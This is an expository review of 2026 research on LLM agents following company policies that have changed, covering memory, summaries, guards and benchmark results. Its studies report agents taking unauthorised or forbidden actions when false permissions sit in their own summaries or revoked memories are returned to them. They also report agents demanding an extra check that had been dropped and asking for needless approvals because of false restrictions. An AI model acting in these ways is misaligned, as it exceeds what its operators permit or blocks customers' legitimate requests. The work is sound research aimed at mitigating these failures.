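An agent that works from a saved copy of the policy does not respond to a change until it rereads the policy. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports 240 runs after a policy change. When the system acted on its saved copy, it broke the new policy in 120 runs and completed none of the 120 actions that the new policy permitted and the task required. When it reread the policy before deciding, it broke the policy once and completed all 120 actions. Also checking the policy's version number prevented that one violation but let through only 83 of the 120 actions.

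Rereading the rules helps only if the new text is where the agent reads them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities for a financial institution. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent could not use the new text until somebody signed it off. Until then it kept demanding the extra check, which the auditors called a control gap. Under the remedy, the sign-off is still required, but affected cases go to a person until it is complete.

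In that case the old rule was stricter, so the delay only inconvenienced customers. A delay is more dangerous when the new rule forbids more. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design proposal, therefore applies tighter rules at once but requires two signatures before looser ones take effect. It assumes that a refusal creates no new security risk. A refusal can still do harm, as when one left a website with a half-converted database, but this policy is a sensible default for refunds.

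The new text should also state which cases it covers. If customers who booked before the change keep their 48 hours, the agent needs both rules for a while.

### Habits from training and from earlier in the task

Companies can train a policy into a model to avoid sending its full text with every request. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a test of this with Qwen-3-32B on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The success rate rose from 26.96% with the policy in the prompt to 28.70% after training, and the input became 34.8% shorter. But a trained model is harder to edit than a prompt. After a policy change, the company has to train the model again, or put the new rule in the prompt and rely on it to override the training.

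Testing a model's outputs may not reveal that it was trained on outdated rules. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned conflicting answers to 32 cases, one under the old rules and the other under the new. When the prompt did not specify which rules applied, both versions produced identical plans for all 80 test inputs. Salas therefore proposes checking the training examples against the current rules instead of judging the model by its outputs.

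The more dangerous failure would be for trained habits to override a new rule in the prompt, but this experiment does not show that happening. To test for it directly, researchers could give the outdated model the new rule and count how often it still follows the old one.

An agent's earlier actions can also affect whether it follows the rules later in the same task. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that work through a queue of items, some of them restricted. After an agent correctly acts on an item whose restriction has been lifted, it becomes more likely to violate the restriction on a similar item. Similarly, an airline agent that grants one announced exception might start granting it to everyone. The experimenters then kept the notice lifting the restriction but edited the record so that the agent appeared to have skipped the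 first item or asked about it. In most of the affected models, the later action changed to match the edited record. Stating each item's status also removed the effect in most of the affected models.

### Stored memories

Many agents save facts and rules between conversations and later retrieve those most similar to the current question. When a rule changes, memory systems often mark the old record as invalid but keep it so that people can check which rule applied at a given time. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five such systems withhold the old record from the agent. In a typical scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. They ran each of nine scenarios ten times with each of nine models.

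Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned both the revoked policy and its replacement. They ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The models received the text of the two records without a date or status, so they had little basis for telling which policy was current.

By default, mem0 withholds records marked as revoked, and it returned them only after the researchers changed a setting. But when they entered the policy change as ordinary text, mem0 did not mark the old policy as revoked, so the default setting could not withhold it. Shen and colleagues propose a filter that removes revoked records before the agent sees them. It works only if the memory system provides each record's status or the old and new records state incompatible values.

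Agents do not always act on a correct memory. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the latest value in 55 cases, but the agents acted on it in only 30. Users can also reintroduce an old rule. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept outdated assumptions in a user's question. Its 400 scenarios concern facts about the user rather than company policies, but a customer who writes "I still have 48 hours to cancel" after the rule has changed could mislead an agent in the same way.

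### A robot that has to discover the change

An agent may also have to work out for itself that a rule has changed. In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that have to follow unwritten rules and learn only whether each completed action was acceptable. For example, if somebody objects when a robot puts a glass beside a laptop near the edge of a table, the robot cannot tell whether to keep drinks away from the laptop or from the edge. The method combines memories of earlier verdicts with guesses at the general rule, but relies on memory alone when a situation is nearly identical to an earlier one.

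In some tests, the rule changed without notice halfway through 40 jobs. An acceptable action scored 1, an unacceptable one −1, and holding off 0. When situations recurred and the rule stayed the same, the method averaged 0.650 per job, and a simpler method based only on memory averaged 0.597. After a rule change, the method averaged 0.298 and the simpler one 0.317. Relying on near-identical memories had helped before the change, but afterward it led the robot to repeat actions that were no longer acceptable.

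In another study, when someone rejected an action, the robot deleted its memories of that action being acceptable in the same situation. This raised the average after a change from 0.351 to 0.378, still far below the 0.883 of a robot that knew the rule.

While the rule stayed the same, letting the robot ask a person up to three questions per site reduced wrong actions in recurring situations from 6.9 to 5.2 per 100 jobs. The evidence that asking helps after the rule changes is much weaker, and extra questions after an error brought no improvement. One likely reason is that the robot asks only when it is uncertain, and an outdated memory can make it confident.

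Zhang and colleagues also compared the *CRAFT* method with GPT-6.1-sol, which could edit its own notes about the rules. In 30 jobs after a rule change, GPT-6.1-sol attempted four wrong actions and the *CRAFT* method attempted nine. The jobs came from only three simulated sites, so this is weak evidence that editable notes help an agent adapt better.

### Summaries the agent writes for itself

A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Many agents then write a summary, discard most of the history and continue from the summary, which often no person reads. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) counts how often these summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the record contradicts. The tasks were synthetic, and each had a ledger of the true permissions.

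In one set of runs, two small open-weight models wrote 2,138 usable summaries. Two AI readers confirmed false restrictions in 39 of them (1.8%) and false permissions in 15 (0.7%). The readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true numbers may be higher.

To measure the effect of a false statement, Chu restarted the agent from the same point four times with the original summary and four times with neutral text in place of the statement. The agent took an unauthorized action in 24 of 120 runs with the false permissions and in 7 of 120 without them. With the full history, it took none. In one case, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. The agent renamed the folder in two of the four runs with that summary and in none of the four with neutral text.

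A later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. All the improvement in the first 120 runs came from one model, gpt-oss-20b. In exploratory checks with two larger models, false permissions led to no unauthorized actions, but nearly all of those cases came from a single type of task.

Removing a false restriction from the summary had less effect. In the test Chu planned in advance, the agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the restriction removed. When the summary stated the true permission instead, they asked in 43. Many of these agents had earlier asked for approval of the wrong target, and removing the restriction gave them no information about which target was right.

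Adding the true permissions without deleting a false approval was also unreliable. When Chu planted false approvals in summaries, the agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the true permissions reduced this only to 42 runs, while removing the planted approval reduced it to 1. A company that changes a rule should therefore delete the old version from the agent's notes as well as add the new one.

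Clearer instructions can prevent some false restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original prompt with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request can require approval. The share of summaries with a confirmed false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

### A plan revised in mid-conversation

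*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests agents whose instructions change during the conversation. The agent receives a purchasing plan whose steps depend on one another, and the user then asks for the steps one at a time. Partway through, a message cancels some steps and changes what others depend on. The agent must carry out every eligible step once when asked, without carrying out cancelled or blocked steps or repeating finished ones unless told to. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B completed the whole conversation without an error when it did not reason before each reply.

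| What the agent receives | Error-free conversations |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| A specific instruction for each request | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses violations | 98% |

In one conversation, the model wrote that the checklist marked a step as done and then ordered the step again. An accurate record therefore helps only if the model acts on it. When the model reasoned before each reply, the last two methods no longer differed significantly.

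The scores come from open Qwen models, and the revisions are to a project plan rather than a company policy. Santos-Grueiro's tests included newer commercial models but changed approvals and individual facts rather than the text of a rule.

### Rules that were written wrongly

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution failures, in which an agent overlooks or misapplies the written policy, from alignment failures, in which it follows the policy exactly but does something the company did not want. In the paper's example, an airline's policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight, but the airline means to compensate anyone affected by the delay. An agent that denies compensation to a delayed customer who keeps her booking has followed the policy as written, and a stricter gate would only enforce the mistake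 more reliably.

PolicyBank is designed to correct such mistakes before deployment. A developer tests the agent and comments on its errors. A second model then reads the conversation and the comments, and revises notes on when the agent may use each tool. On tasks with a flawed policy, earlier memory methods almost always failed, while PolicyBank closed as much as 82% of the gap to a human reference.

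This also lets the feedback change the rules. Choi and colleagues built their test from cases in which τ-bench's expected answers contradict its written policy, and they treat the answers as the company's true intention. They point out that benchmark developers would normally treat the answers as errors and correct them to match the policy. An agent that sees only the contradiction cannot know whether the answer or the policy is wrong, so a developer's mistake could change a correct rule.

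An agent can overgeneralize even from a justified correction. The airline's insurance covers cancellations due to health or weather, but in one task the expected answer is to refund an insured customer whose plans have changed. The agent might conclude that insurance covers any unforeseen event, or that insured customers always get a refund. As with the glass beside the laptop, one correction is consistent with several rules. If customers complain about wrongful refusals but not wrongful refunds, most of the feedback will also push the agent towards permitting more, and its errors may accumulate in that direction.

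*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in other tasks. Models that kept rewriting their notes drew lessons that were too general, and one agent became worse at the same problems it had based its notes on. A company can limit this risk by treating each revised rule as a proposal and having the policy's owner approve any that permits more than the rule it replaces.

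Notes based on an old policy also need checking when the policy changes. Rechecking only those with a recorded link to the revised clause can miss conflicts if links are missing. Salas tested this method on training examples, using six synthetic policy changes that created 40 conflicts with existing examples. Following the recorded links found all 40 conflicts, but only 34 after Salas removed one link per change. Rechecking everything avoids this dependence on complete records.

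### Checking each action against the current policy

A separate checker can read the current policy each time the agent proposes an action. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) placed a second model between an airline's customer-service agent and the booking system. Before any change to a booking, this model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the proposed action. It then allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's consent.

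The table shows results for 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it correctly in all four attempts. ToolGuard, an earlier system, translates the policy into code that checks the details of an action but cannot read the conversation.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
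| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents reliably handled the 24 tasks in which they had to refuse a request. The other 26 tasks called for a permitted change, so a checker could make an agent fail them by wrongly blocking an action. Sonnet reliably completed 13 of these without a checker, 15 with PolicyGuard and 5 with ToolGuard. PolicyGuard's gains for individual agents are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, but the combined results support an overall improvement.

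When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the checker without the checklist, GPT 5.4 failed all 104 attempts at a permitted change, because the checker could not determine whether the customer had agreed.

After a policy change, the operator has to replace the policy text and have a model generate new checklists. If the operator forgets the checklists, the checker gets the new rules from the text and conflicting old rules from the checklists.

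In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, as a guard, using simulated actions that complied with a policy or broke it. The table compares this guard with Claude Sonnet 5 following the policy in its own prompt, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard without special training. Half of the test requests were meant to provoke a violation, and the other half were harmless.

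| Protection | Violations carried out | Harmless requests blocked | Violations, unfamiliar scenarios | Harmless blocked, unfamiliar scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Haiku as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Without a policy or a guard, the agent carried out over 98% of the violations, so the prompt already prevented most of them. The trained guard let through 40 to 44% fewer violations than the prompt did. Its advantage over Haiku is clearest in unfamiliar scenarios.

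The guard receives the written policy as an input, much as a limit-conditioned agent in reinforcement learning receives its current limit. If a company lowers a transfer limit from $500 to $300, it only has to change the policy's text. A new kind of rule may require more training, because the examples cover only ten types of policy, such as spending limits and access to other people's records. In every test case, a single action was enough to identify the violation, so the results show little about rules that depend on a whole conversation.

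### What telling and enforcing leave exposed

Telling the agent about a new rule is quick and works for rules that are hard to turn into code. But the agent may still break the rule because of old memories or false summaries, or because the model fails to follow a rule it was given. A program outside the agent can enforce the rule without relying on the agent to follow it, but that program can contain mistakes.

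Zhang, Kweon and Han translated the airline policy in τ²-bench into a gate, which raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy. In another benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent must recognise from free text when an action is due. The smaller agent did worse with a gate that enforced another model's judgement of the timing than with no help. Commit-time authorization has the same limit, because it can enforce a revised rule only after somebody has translated it into conditions that a program can check.

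A gate also cannot make the agent do something. If the airline starts requiring agents to offer compensation for delays, a gate can block wrong payments but can't make the agent bring up the subject. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this by converting the policy into a map of the steps an agent has to follow. A second model tracks the agent's position on the map and gives it the next step before each reply.

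With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuide raised reliable success on telecom support tasks from 19% to 61%, while PolicyGuard reached only 20%. These tasks require long sequences of troubleshooting steps, many of which change nothing in the company's systems and so never trigger PolicyGuard. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide scored higher overall (62% versus 58%) but handled forbidden requests less reliably. PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again can make the change.

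The map takes more work to update than a paragraph of text. A model generates it in several stages, and Kang and colleagues checked the results by hand against the policy. If a conversation is already under way, its saved position on the old map may not exist on the new one. In that case, the operator has to restart the procedure or work out which completed steps still count.

Checks on bookings and payments do not cover what the agent tells customers. If the agent promises a refund under the old 48-hour rule, PolicyGuard does not run, because the promise changes no booking. The checker can block the refund later, but by then the customer may have cancelled the trip because of the promise. PolicyGuide can give the agent the right rule before it replies, but it does not stop the agent from stating the old one.
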